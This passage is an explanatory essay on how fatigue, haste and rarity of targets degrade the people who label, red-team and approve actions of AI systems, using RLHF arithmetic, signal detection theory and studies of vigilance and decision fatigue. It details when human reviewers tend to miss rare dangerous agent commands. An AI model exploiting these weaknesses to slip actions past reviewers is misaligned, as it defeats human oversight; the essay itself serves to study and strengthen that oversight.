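# Fatigue, time pressure and stress in the people who evaluate and oversee AI

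## What a human judgment of an AI system measures

Companies depend on people to judge the AI systems they build. Some of these people compare a system's answers and say which is better, some try to make the system misbehave, and some approve or refuse the actions it proposes. Developers read the results as information about the AI, but the results also depend to some degree on how long the people had been working, how fast they had to go, and what they thought would happen to them if they got it wrong. Fatigue, time pressure and stress are common in this work. The question of how much they distort judgments of AI is fairly new, and there is much less evidence on it than on the same question in medicine or air traffic control.

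Suppose a rater, someone paid to label AI outputs, compares two answers to a question about mixing two medicines early in her shift. Answer A is long and ends with a warning. Answer B is short and confident, and leaves the warning out. She picks A. In the fifth hour of the shift, she sees the same pair again and picks B. She may be tired and no longer reading to the end of A, or she may be behind on her quota. Or the two answers may always have seemed about equal to her, and she could have switched at any hour. No one can tell from the two labels alone which of these happened.

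People sometimes change their minds when they judge the same pair of answers again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They favoured the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". The study didn't measure how tired they were, so it provides no evidence about fatigue. Experts in other fields are inconsistent too. *(De)Noise* (2024) cites a correlation of only 0.61 between two readings of the same biopsy by the same pathologist. However, annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) gave highly stable ratings when they saw a pair again after a long delay with the order reversed. They were rating how similar two responses were, which may be easier to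 judge consistently.

### The work, and what becomes of it

A preference label records which of two outputs a rater preferred. Developers collect these labels because people can often say which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject. The labels are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The developer first trains a language model on example answers, then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices by giving each output a score. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The raters' choices therefore affect the language model indirectly, through a reward model that also scores outputs no rater saw.

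Raters often use a graded scale, from "A much better" to "B much better". According to Lambert, almost everyone then reduces the grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. This is a little worrying given the repeat figures above, because a choice that people reproduced 59% of the time is treated the same as one they reproduced 74% of the time.

Red-teaming is a deliberate search for failures. A red-teamer tries to get a system to give dangerous instructions, leak private data or break its own rules, and reports whatever worked. A report with no failures may mean that the system is robust, or that the red-teamer got tired and ran out of ideas.

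In reviews of AI actions, a person approves or rejects an action proposed by an agent, a system that carries out tasks by running commands, editing files or sending messages. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 volunteers each made 12 such decisions. Real users make far more: according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), developers who use the company's programming agent face dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day, often in the middle of other work. A single mistake matters more here than in preference labeling, where each label is one data point among thousands, because the agent carries out any action the reviewer approves.

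### Evaluator state

An evaluator is anyone whose judgment of an AI system is recorded or relied on. An evaluator's state is their temporary condition while judging, and they may be tired, rushed, anxious, or none of these. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) defines a rater's state similarly, as a current internal configuration that includes feelings and attention, and separates it from the external circumstances of the work. The distinction matters because people in the same circumstances can be in different states. For example, two people on the same ten-hour shift may not be equally exhausted.

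A rater's state also differs from lasting traits such as expertise, values or cultural background. A pharmacist may prefer answer A because of what she knows, and she will still know it in the fifth hour. Researchers can mostly avoid confusing the effects of state and traits by comparing her judgments with her own at other times rather than with another rater's.

Annotators can also disagree honestly because they interpret a criterion differently, and rest will not resolve that disagreement. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether RLHF labels reflect real preferences, gives the example of the word "helpful". One annotator takes it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. They will disagree with one another even if each applies their own reading consistently all day.

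Carelessness is the hardest to separate from a rater's state, because a tired rater and a careless one can leave identical labels. The difference is that the careless rater was not trying even at the start of the day. Many projects screen for carelessness with attention checks, which are items that anyone who is reading will get right. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency persisted among annotators who passed such checks and were consistent on unambiguous items.

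They attribute it, however, to people often having no settled preference to report, rather than to fatigue. One annotator scored the same exchange, a user typing "Hello" and the AI greeting the user back, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. It is hard to say what a stable opinion about that exchange would be. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence that the rater's state has changed. Changes that follow hours worked, deadlines or exposure to distressing material would be much better evidence, if they appeared across many raters and the mix of items were held constant.

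That kind of check needs data that usually do not exist. A rater's state is a hidden variable, meaning that it influences the labels but does not appear among them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write that an analyst typically gets the prompt, the candidate responses and the label, often a timestamp, and sometimes a reliable rater identifier. Time on task, breaks, workload and the material a rater has already seen are usually missing. Ghafouri and colleagues are more pessimistic, and write that the more widely used datasets lack the repeated items or the timing information that a consistency check requires. The two papers may describe different datasets. A timestamp is not much use without a rater identifier, because a label made at two in the afternoon could come from one rater's fifth hour of work or another's first.

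*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style survey, already says that human judgments vary with fatigue, and it lists annotator drift as a common source of error. Lambert also teaches his students that preferences drift both during and after labelling. But listing a source of error doesn't show how large it is, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say explicitly that they offer a hypothesis and a way to test it, with no measured effect.

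### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Whether evaluator state matters much depends on what kind of error it produces. Classical test theory, which Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, apply to tests of how well people work with AI, writes an observed score as a true score plus an error:

X = T + E

Averaging many judgments removes most random noise, the errors that scatter evenly around zero, but it does not reduce systematic bias, the errors that tend in one direction.

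Suppose rested raters would choose the longer of two answers 60% of the time. Chance will typically move the observed share by about five points in either direction with 100 labels, and by about half a point with 10,000. But if half the labels come from tired raters, who choose the longer answer only 50% of the time because it takes more effort to read, the observed share will settle at 55%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions won't correct this error, and it will make the developer more confident in the wrong number.

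Examiners call this problem drift in severity. Peh and colleagues note that a rater's strictness can change over time and needs monitoring, so a script's mark may depend on when it is read. Fatigue could plausibly make the choices of someone rating AI outputs more haphazard, or it could bias them consistently toward whatever is quicker to read. Which of these happens is an empirical question.

### From choices to scores

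Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for turning comparisons into scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts that raters will choose A 50% of the time. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the prediction rises to about 73%.

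The standard formula has no term for who is choosing or when, although it can be extended to make the scores depend on the rater's state. It therefore treats the choices of the rater who chose A in the first hour and B in the fifth as ordinary variation. If one answer has a 73% chance of being chosen, two independent choices will disagree about 39% of the time, even without tiredness. If her two labels were all the data, the best fit would assign both answers the same score, so the warning at the end of A would give it no advantage.

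The same arithmetic can explain the inconsistency in the repeat study without any special cause. Leaving ties aside, if people had an independent 80% chance of choosing the better answer each time they judged a pair, they would agree with their earlier choices 68% of the time, which is the rate found among the ten participants.

Even if fatigue only made raters' choices more random, its effect on the scores would not fully average out. If raters choose by coin flip on one comparison in five and by the formula on the rest, the share of comparisons in which they pick the better answer falls from 73% to about 68%. A reward model fitted to that share will infer a score difference of 0.78 where the true one is 1, and collecting more labels will not correct the error. The answers stay in the right order, but the better one looks less superior than it is.

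### Sensitivity and criterion

Developers collect preferences when there is no right answer to check against. Judgments about an agent's actions can be checked, at least in principle, because a command either would have deleted the database or would not have. Psychologists use signal detection theory to study judgments of this sort, and several researchers have applied it to AI. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose it as a framework for studying how people catch inaccurate and unfair outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also treats monitoring AI systems as a detection task, which lapses of attention or motivation can impair.

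The theory assumes that each case gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Bad cases tend to produce more evidence than good ones, but the process is noisy and the two distributions overlap, as *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains for airport screeners. For example, a toothpaste tube can look more alarming than a well-hidden knife. The reviewer therefore sets a threshold and rejects any case whose evidence exceeds it.

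Two numbers describe the reviewer. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average bad case and the average good case, in units of the spread of the evidence. The response criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them; a higher c means that the reviewer needs more evidence before calling an action bad. If both distributions are bell curves of equal width, then

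hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A hit is a bad action that the reviewer rejects, and a false alarm is a good action that the reviewer rejects. The table compares three reviewers, each of whom sees 1,000 actions of which 20 are bad.

| Reviewer | d′ | c | Bad actions rejected | Good actions rejected | Correct decisions in 1,000 |
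|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% | 841 |
| More lenient | 2 | 1 | 50% | 2% | 968 |
| Less discerning | 1 | 0 | 69% | 31% | 691 |

The lenient reviewer and the less discerning one both miss more bad actions than the baseline reviewer does. The lenient reviewer can still tell good actions from bad as well as before, but lets doubtful cases through. Moving the threshold back, by changing the instructions or the consequences of a mistake, would restore the 84% detection rate. The less discerning reviewer, at d′ = 1, would have to lower the threshold to c = −0.5 to catch 84% of bad actions, and would then reject half of all good actions. This reviewer instead needs rest, more time or better information about each action.

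The last column shows how accuracy can mislead. Because bad actions are rare, the lenient reviewer has by far the best score despite letting half of them through. Someone who approved everything without looking would score even higher, at 980. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with AI reviewers. Five language models were asked to accept or reject recommendations, each accompanied by a more or less detailed account of how it had been checked. The models caught at least 99% of the planted errors at every level of detail. But in the most susceptible model, the share of correct recommendations wrongly rejected rose from 58% to 96% as the accounts grew more elaborate. Counting only the errors caught would have missed this change. Whether human reviewers would react the same way is a separate question.

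Both d′ and c can be calculated from the observed hit and false alarm rates. If z is the inverse of Φ, then d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate) and c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]. *The differential effect of chronological age and brain age on cognitive fatigue* uses these formulas to track people through tiring tasks. Psychologists call a high criterion "conservative", meaning slow to report a target, so a reviewer who is conservative in this sense is lenient toward the AI.

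The calculation needs the false alarm rate as well as the hit rate, and studies of oversight do not always report both. In an experiment that Anthropic reports, 1,053 paid testers rejected a planted dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. That figure could come from testers who are good at telling dangerous commands from safe ones but rarely reject anything (d′ = 2, c = 2.1), or from testers who cannot tell them apart at all (d′ = 0, c = 1.1). The first group would reject about 1 in 1,000 harmless commands, and the second would reject 136 in 1,000. Anthropic also reports that ordinary users reject about 3% of permission prompts, which suggests a high threshold, but those users are different people working on their own projects, and some of what they reject is presumably not harmless.

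## Fatigue and the conditions mistaken for it

If raters become less likely to pick longer answers as a shift goes on, that is a time-on-task effect, meaning a change in judgments over a session, whatever its cause. Conditions other than tiredness can produce one, and a break will fix only some of them. Practice can also hide fatigue by having the opposite effect. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research on monitoring, mentions observers who improved from one day to the next, catching more signals and raising fewer false alarms.

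Fatigue is a reduced ability or willingness to exert mental effort after sustained work. The distinction between ability and willingness matters because someone who can no longer concentrate needs rest, while someone who is unwilling to might concentrate again for a bonus. A tired reviewer who reads less carefully should have lower sensitivity, meaning they are worse at telling good actions from bad ones. Their response criterion, or tendency to approve or reject, could shift either way, depending on which is less trouble. Fatigue could also make reviewers faster or slower. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, studied nurses on a medical telephone line and declined to predict how tiredness would change the length of a call. Tired nurses might ask fewer questions, or they might need longer to take in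 each answer.

The vigilance decrement is the decline in detecting rare signals during prolonged monitoring. Decision fatigue is the claim that making many decisions lowers the quality of later ones, whether or not the task involves rare signals. Boredom is the discomfort of monotonous work, and it can make people stop paying attention even in the first hour of a shift after a good night's sleep. Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus. A developer who has clicked through 200 permission prompts may barely notice the next one, even without being tired. The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare, and it also affects rested people.

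The table gives the predictions for someone looking for bad items. Those for boredom and habituation are based more on the definitions than on experiments.

| Condition | Sensitivity | Criterion for calling an item bad | Speed | Should a break help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Falls | Moves toward whichever answer takes less effort | Slower, or faster if the person reads less | Yes |
| Vigilance decrement | Disputed | Rises | Slower responses to signals | Yes, even a short one |
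| Decision fatigue | Falls | Moves toward a habitual or cautious choice | Unclear | Yes |
| Boredom | Intact while the person attends | Seems to rise, because lapses reduce hits and false alarms together | Uneven | Yes, but a change of task may do as well |
| Habituation | Falls for the repeated stimulus | May rise | Faster dismissals | Partly; changing the stimulus may do more |
| Low-prevalence effect | Mostly unchanged | Rises | Quicker to answer "nothing there" | No |

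### Watching for rare signals

During the Second World War, British aircrews used radar to search for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. The longer the operators had been on watch, the more submarines they missed, although they were well trained and had good reason to pay attention. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why.

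Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes a clock Mackworth built, with a six-inch pointer that moved around a blank white face one step per second and occasionally skipped one. Participants had to report the skips, which came 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred steps. Some people watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours separated by a half-hour break.

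*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on the research behind military monitoring tasks, reports that detection fell by about 10% after the first 30 minutes of a two-hour task and then declined more slowly. People who took a break recovered completely. Later experiments found that the decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. This is much faster than the tiredness most people associate with the end of a long shift.

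Mackworth also tried two additions to the two-hour watch. In one, participants waited for a telephone call while they watched. Waiting made their detection worse overall, but it rose sharply when the call came after an hour with a message encouraging them to try harder. In the other, they followed an aircraft on a second display and were told in advance to expect more signals when it entered a danger zone. This made no difference. The telephone result suggests that people who had been missing signals for half an hour could still see them. It is less clear why the call helped. Klein and Feltmate treat it as an interruption, like the break, and write that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

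A falling detection rate could mean that observers have become less sensitive to signals or more reluctant to report them (a higher criterion). Researchers have disagreed about which since 1963, when Broadbent and Gregory reported that the criterion rose while sensitivity stayed the same. Jane Mackworth and Taylor, using a different clock task, reported a loss of sensitivity. In the 1970s Parasuraman seemed to reconcile these findings. In the studies he reviewed, sensitivity fell only where events came quickly and the observer had to compare each one with a remembered standard, and not always then. But in 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies and found a loss of sensitivity in the great majority of them, averaging 0.71 on a standardised scale.

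Thomson and colleagues later argued that shifts in criterion can look like losses of sensitivity when false alarms are very rare. Suppose an observer has a constant d′ of 3, and the criterion rises from 1 in the first half of a watch to 1.5 in the second. Hits fall from 69% to 50%, and false alarms fall from 0.6% to 0.1%. If each half contains only 100 harmless events, the observer may well raise no false alarms in either. The formula for d′ cannot use a rate of zero, so researchers often count zero as half a false alarm, which here gives a rate of 0.5%. Measured d′ then drops from about 3.1 to 2.6, even though the observer's true d′ has not changed.

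To test this, Thomson and colleagues asked people to respond to words for four-legged animals. One group also saw lures, words for animals without four legs, as often as it saw the targets. The lures produced enough false alarms to measure. When the researchers compared targets with lures alone, the criterion rose over time but sensitivity did not fall. Klein and Feltmate accept that such artefacts occur, but they agree with Fraulini and colleagues that Thomson's group ignored large parts of the literature. They think it is too early to conclude that sensitivity never really falls.

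People may also stop looking for a while. Suppose that the baseline reviewer, with d′ = 2 and c = 0, approves everything without reading it for a third of the session. Her hit rate drops from 84% to 56% and her false alarm rate from 16% to 11%, which gives d′ = 1.4 and c = 0.55. She seems both less discerning and more lenient, but her judgment is unchanged on the items she reads. Klein and Feltmate describe a reanalysis of a large attention experiment that found evidence for lapses instead of a loss of sensitivity once the model allowed for lapses.

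### Why monitoring gets worse

The oldest theory still in favour is that attention draws on a limited resource, which monitoring uses up faster than the brain can restore it. The effect of pace fits this well. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect fewer signals when harmless events come faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same, and that the decline over time tends to be steeper. Performance is also worse when events come at irregular intervals, which leaves the observer without small rests in between. In an experiment by Fisk and Schneider, people who had practised a detection task for several hundred trials, until it took little effort, showed no decline. But the theory doesn't easily explain why a ringing telephone can restore performance, since an interruption like that should not replenish a depleted resource.

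Underload theories start from the opposite premise, that monitoring demands too little to keep the mind from wandering. Adams and colleagues had people watch between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline in detection, although participants missed many signals throughout. That is hard to explain if harder work drains people faster. But with three displays, Jerison found that detection got worse from the first signal. Loeb and colleagues found that extra demand helps only up to a fairly low level, after which the decline returns. Neither theory easily explains all of these results.

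A newer idea is that effort feels unpleasant because attention spent on one thing is not available for others. Economists call this lost alternative an opportunity cost. An observer who has watched a pointer for half an hour and seen little of interest has good reason to think about something else, and more reason as time passes. On this view, the observer hasn't run out of anything, so a new reason to pay attention should restore performance at once. The telephone call fits this explanation, but the danger zone doesn't, because a warning of more signals should have made watching seem more worthwhile.

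Part of the decline may come from observers' expectations rather than from any of these mechanisms. Observers often begin by reporting more signals than there are, then learn how rare signals are and report fewer. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 published studies that supports this explanation of the rising criterion. Expectations can't explain the whole decline, because a half-hour break restored the performance of Mackworth's participants and should not have made them forget how rare the skips were.

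Klein and Feltmate expect no single theory to prevail, and think that several of these mechanisms often operate at once. That's probably right, but it makes it harder for employers to know how to help reviewers, because each mechanism calls for a different remedy. Reviewers need shorter sessions if a resource runs out, more variety if the work is too dull, and a better reason to make an effort if it has stopped seeming worthwhile.

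### Missing what is rare

People searching for something are more likely to miss it when it is rare. In a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, participants searching a series of displays missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a game about finding illegal items spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

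Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the regular workload of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a single session, where half the cases were positive. According to *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*, radiologists missed 30% of these cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session. A laboratory session differs from a working clinic in other ways too, so prevalence may not explain the whole gap.

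A higher criterion is a reasonable response to rarity if all mistakes cost the same. In the bell-curve model, the criterion that produces the fewest errors is

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

where p is the share of bad items. For the baseline reviewer, the best criterion is 0 when half the items are bad. When only 2% are, it rises to 1.95 and she catches just 17% of them, which is a terrible result where a miss means an undetected cancer or a deleted database. If a miss is 49 times as costly as a false alarm, the best criterion goes back to 0. The trouble is that people seem to adjust to the frequency of targets without much regard to the cost of missing one.

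Searchers also give up sooner. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* lists early termination of the search alongside a stricter criterion as possible causes of the effect. Some misses in the laboratory are hasty key presses, which people can catch if allowed to correct their last response, but haste is unlikely to be the main cause. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of reducing the effect, including slower responses and searching in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, worked. These bursts also raised the number of false alarms, as one would expect if they lowered the criterion and left sensitivity unchanged.

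*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) offers a different explanation, that people disengage more often when targets are rare. If so, the low-prevalence effect and the vigilance decrement have more in common than researchers have assumed. They are hard to separate in practice, because showing someone 20 targets at 1% prevalence takes about 2,000 images, and looking through that many is tedious. But vigilance experiments use brief signals, whereas a screening image stays in view until the reader moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out. A radar operator who looks away for a moment may therefore miss a signal that is gone when they look back, while a radiologist can still examine the image.

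### Does deciding wear people out?

Most judgments don't involve searching for something rare. The claim that these also get worse with repetition is well known in large part because of one study. In 2011 Danziger and colleagues reported that Israeli judges granted parole in about 65% of cases at the start of a session and in almost none by the end. After a food break the rate returned to about 65%. The researchers treated the order of the cases as effectively random and concluded that judges who have made many decisions fall back on the easiest one, which is to leave the prisoner in prison.

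Weinshall-Margel and Shapard soon objected that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer tended to come last before a break, and they were less likely to get parole regardless of timing. Glöckner objected to the size of the effect, because favourable rulings take longer. A judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will therefore end the session with a run of refusals, even if the judge isn't tired. Andersson and colleagues mention an unpublished replication that found a weaker effect. A later study of 39,157 American bail decisions found small and inconsistent effects; it is included in Choudhury and Saravanan's *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (2026).

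The theory behind decision fatigue has fared worse. It comes from ego depletion, the idea that every act of self-control draws on one limited supply. Two large tests found effects close to zero, about 0.04 standard deviations across 23 laboratories (Hagger and colleagues, 2016) and about 0.06 across 36 (Vohs and colleagues, 2021). Both were preregistered, meaning the researchers fixed the hypothesis and the analysis before they saw the data. Choudhury and Saravanan write that theorists now point to shifts in motivation and attention instead. Decisions could therefore still get worse over a day for reasons other than depleted willpower.

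Andersson and colleagues tested whether decisions change at all, using calls to 1177, a Swedish medical advice line. Nurses on the line rate how urgently each caller needs care, from 0 ("wait") to 4 ("immediately"). The researchers first explored 203,100 calls to find fair comparisons. A journal accepted their plan before they had access to the new data, which covered 231,076 calls handled by 174 nurses.

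The main comparison uses the early afternoon, when nurses near the end of a morning shift take calls alongside nurses who have just arrived. The first group had worked 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, and the second had worked 0.6 hours and taken about 4. Calls go to whoever is free in close to random order, so both groups should get the same mix of patients. The second comparison uses busy stretches with at least five calls both before and after a break of 8 to 40 minutes. The two comparisons used 9,648 and 4,940 calls, a small part of the total.

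The researchers reasoned that gathering information takes more effort when a nurse is tired, so she will gather less and rely more on what she already expects. They therefore predicted that tired nurses would more often choose their own most common rating for that type of complaint. They also predicted higher urgency ratings, since sending a doubtful case to a doctor is safer and easier than asking more questions. They evaluated each prediction with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another.

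| Prediction | Comparison | Estimated effect (95% interval) | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| More habitual ratings | Late in a shift vs early | Odds ratio 1.07 (0.94 to 1.20) | 67 |
| More habitual ratings | Before a break vs after | Odds ratio 0.91 (0.77 to 1.06) | 26 |
| Higher urgency | Late in a shift vs early | 0.05 standard deviations (−0.002 to 0.10) | 22 |
| Higher urgency | Before a break vs after | −0.04 standard deviations (−0.10 to 0.02) | 48 |

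All four results favour no effect by a factor of more than 22, and both effects around breaks go in the opposite direction to what decision fatigue predicts. Andersson and colleagues conclude that the findings cast serious doubt on decision fatigue as a general phenomenon.

However, the Bayes factors look more decisive than they are. They depend on how large an effect the researchers considered plausible beforehand, and these models used a prior standard deviation of 10 for the effect, on an urgency scale that runs only from 0 to 4. When a hypothesis allows for enormous effects, a small observed effect counts against it. The interval in the third row barely includes zero, and the same estimate would give a Bayes factor close to 1 if the prior were scaled to 0.2 standard deviations, the effect size the study was designed to detect. The intervals are a better guide. They are consistent with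 a small effect, up to about half the size the study was designed to detect, and rule out an effect close to the size of the parole result.

The study also doesn't measure whether the nurses were right. A tired nurse who overrated some patients and underrated others could have the same average as a fresh one. The researchers didn't measure tiredness itself, and they inferred shifts and breaks from the gaps between calls. The nurses worked with a decision support system that prompts them by symptom, which may have protected them from the effects of fatigue.

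The study shows how easily a change in who is calling can be mistaken for decision fatigue. Nurses gave the highest rating to 14.8% of callers at around eight in the morning, 19.3% at six in the evening and 21.1% at midnight. Different people call at night, when local clinics are closed, and the pattern largely vanished once the researchers compared nurses working at the same time.

### The evidence on the other side

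The same problem affects the best evidence in favour. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions*, analysed 262,456 consultations with 2,909 Australian doctors. With every 15 additional patients in a day, the odds that a doctor prescribed antibiotics rose by 8.7%, while the odds fell by 22% for statins, which lower cholesterol, and by 25% for osteoporosis drugs. The theory predicts these opposite trends, because agreeing to antibiotics is easier than explaining why they won't help, while patients need some persuading to take a preventive drug. All three trends also appeared in data from a decade earlier.

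Maier and colleagues also expected doctors to prescribe more opioids and more benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, as the day went on, but opioid prescribing showed no clear change and benzodiazepine prescribing fell. More importantly, patients don't arrive in random order. Someone who wakes up with a sore throat may get the last appointment of the day because routine checks, booked weeks ahead, have filled the earlier ones. The researchers adjusted for age, sex and several other characteristics, but not the reason for the visit.

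*Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi et al., 2026) examined two million visits to Israeli army clinics and found mixed results. Doctors granted sick leave in 12.4% of visits at 8 a.m. and 8.0% at 4 p.m. Emergency referrals rose from 2.3% to 3.0% by noon, fell to 2.4% after lunch and rose to 3.0% again, as one would expect if doctors tire and then recover. However, the sick leave rate did not rise again after lunch, and antibiotics for respiratory infections showed no consistent trend, unlike in Australia. Gutman and colleagues interpret the changes as decision fatigue, but sick leave may also fall because soldiers who are really ill come in early.

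In finance, forecasts of company earnings can be checked against the actual figures, so their accuracy is closer to a measure of decision quality than anything in the medical studies. One study of 605,835 such forecasts, included in Choudhury and Saravanan's review, found that analysts became less accurate and relied more on shortcuts such as round numbers as they issued more forecasts in a day. But the analysts chose their own order and dealt with important firms first, so the later forecasts may have been worse partly because the analysts cared less about them.

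The closest contrast with the Swedish result comes from Allan and colleagues' earlier study of 150 nurses on another medical helpline, who made more cautious decisions the longer they had gone without a break. The Swedish comparisons deserve more weight, because the researchers committed to them in advance and the overlap between shifts largely removes the differences between patients. They rule out a large change in how nurses rate calls, but they are much weaker evidence on whether tired people make more mistakes. None of these field studies combines a near-random order of cases with a known right answer for each one.

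### Which AI tasks resemble which

Approving an agent's actions mostly means searching for rare dangerous commands. This is more like reading mammograms than watching Mackworth's clock, where signals pass quickly, because each request stays on the screen until the reviewer answers it. The low-prevalence effect, in which people miss targets more often when they are rare, is therefore the better model. Even rested reviewers should miss many dangerous commands, so a developer's miss in the fifth hour may not be due to fatigue, and shorter shifts alone won't fix the problem. The requests also look alike, which encourages habituation.

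Watching an agent work in real time is closer to radar duty. If the reviewer has to step in before a command takes effect, a lapse of a few seconds can be enough to miss it. The laboratory results suggest that reviewers will get worse at this within half an hour, long before they would describe themselves as tired, and that even brief interruptions may help. Agent logs are more varied than a moving pointer, but it's unclear how much that variety protects reviewers from this decline, because the results on complex displays conflict.

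Preference labelling is more like the nurses' work, a series of separate judgments with no rare target. Raters can still fall into habits, such as choosing the shorter answer or the first one, though the Swedish results give some reason to doubt that this happens quickly. That reassurance is weak because a nurse typically took 21 calls in a shift, with almost five minutes between them and a patient on the line each time. A rater may go straight from one comparison to the next and, with no patient waiting, have much less reason to keep making an effort.

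A rater who flags harmful outputs is judging each output separately if half of them are harmful, but searching for rare targets if only one in 500 is, even though the job title, screen and instructions are the same. If harmful outputs become rarer during a project, perhaps because the AI is improving, raters will probably start to miss a larger share of those that remain. On a chart of detection rate against weeks worked, this decline would look just like fatigue.

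## Time pressure and perceived threat

A rater can feel rushed or threatened within minutes of starting a shift, long before she is tired. Time pressure and threat often occur together, because people mostly worry about a deadline when missing it would have bad consequences. Researchers have mostly studied them separately, though. Psychologists have a good mathematical account of how time pressure affects simple choices but nothing comparable for threat, and their experiments conflict on whether threat makes decisions worse.

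### Trading accuracy for speed

People usually make more mistakes when they decide faster, which psychologists call the speed–accuracy trade-off. The standard explanation is Ratcliff's drift-diffusion model, which describes a choice between two options. Evidence arrives in small, noisy pieces. A running total goes up when a piece favours one option and down when it favours the other, and the person answers when the total reaches a boundary, at +a or −a. The total moves towards the better option at an average speed v, the drift rate, which is higher when the options are easier to tell apart. Because the evidence is noisy, the total sometimes reaches the wrong boundary first.

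If the total starts at zero and the noise has unit size, then

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−2av))

mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(av)

where tanh(x) is close to x when x is small and levels off at 1 when x is large. Time is in arbitrary units. It leaves out anything that doesn't depend on the evidence, such as pressing the key, which *The EZ diffusion model provides a powerful test of simple empirical effects* treats as a constant added to every response.

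With v = 1 and a = 1, the person gets 88% of decisions right and takes 0.76 units of time on average. Halving a to 0.5 reduces accuracy to 73% and the average time to 0.23 units, so the last 15 percentage points of accuracy take about 70% of the time.

People seem to be able to move their boundaries when asked. *Empirical validation of the diffusion model for recognition memory* compared people told to be fast with people told to be accurate on a test of whether they had seen an item before. The fitted distance between the boundaries was 0.08 in the fast group and 0.17 in the accurate group. The drift rate was also higher in the fast group (0.08 against 0.05), perhaps because people in a hurry concentrate harder. This is some evidence against the idea that haste changes only the boundaries.

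A low boundary can even be worthwhile. In the time a careful rater takes to make 100 choices at a = 1, 88 of them right, a hurried rater at a = 0.5 could make about 330, 241 of them right. *When natural selection should optimize speed-accuracy trade-offs* points out that the model is a special case of a statistically optimal procedure for deciding when to stop gathering evidence, so stopping early can be rational when time is valuable. A developer who averages over thousands of labels might reasonably prefer the 330 choices. The same trade-off would be terrible for someone reviewing an agent's actions, because a reviewer's mistakes don't average out.

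### What haste does to a preference label

If the drift rate is proportional to the difference in quality between two answers, the formula for P(correct) is the Bradley–Terry formula with a score difference of 2av. Halving the boundary a therefore halves every score difference. The answers keep their order but look closer in quality than they are, as also happens when raters sometimes choose by coin flip. This would be fairly harmless if haste had no other effects.

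Haste is more harmful if one answer has a head start. The running total doesn't have to begin at zero, and *Paper-Based Assessment of the Effects of Aging on Response Time* describes its starting point as a preference for one response that exists before any evidence comes in. A rater might lean towards whichever answer is on the left, for instance. If the total starts at z, where positive values favour A, then

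P(A) = [1 − exp(−2v(a + z))] / [1 − exp(−4av)]

When two answers are equally good, the probability of choosing A reduces to (a + z)/2a. A head start of z = 0.2 therefore gives A 60% of the choices when a = 1 and 70% when a = 0.5. The same head start has a larger effect at the lower a because a hurried rater collects less evidence that could counteract it.

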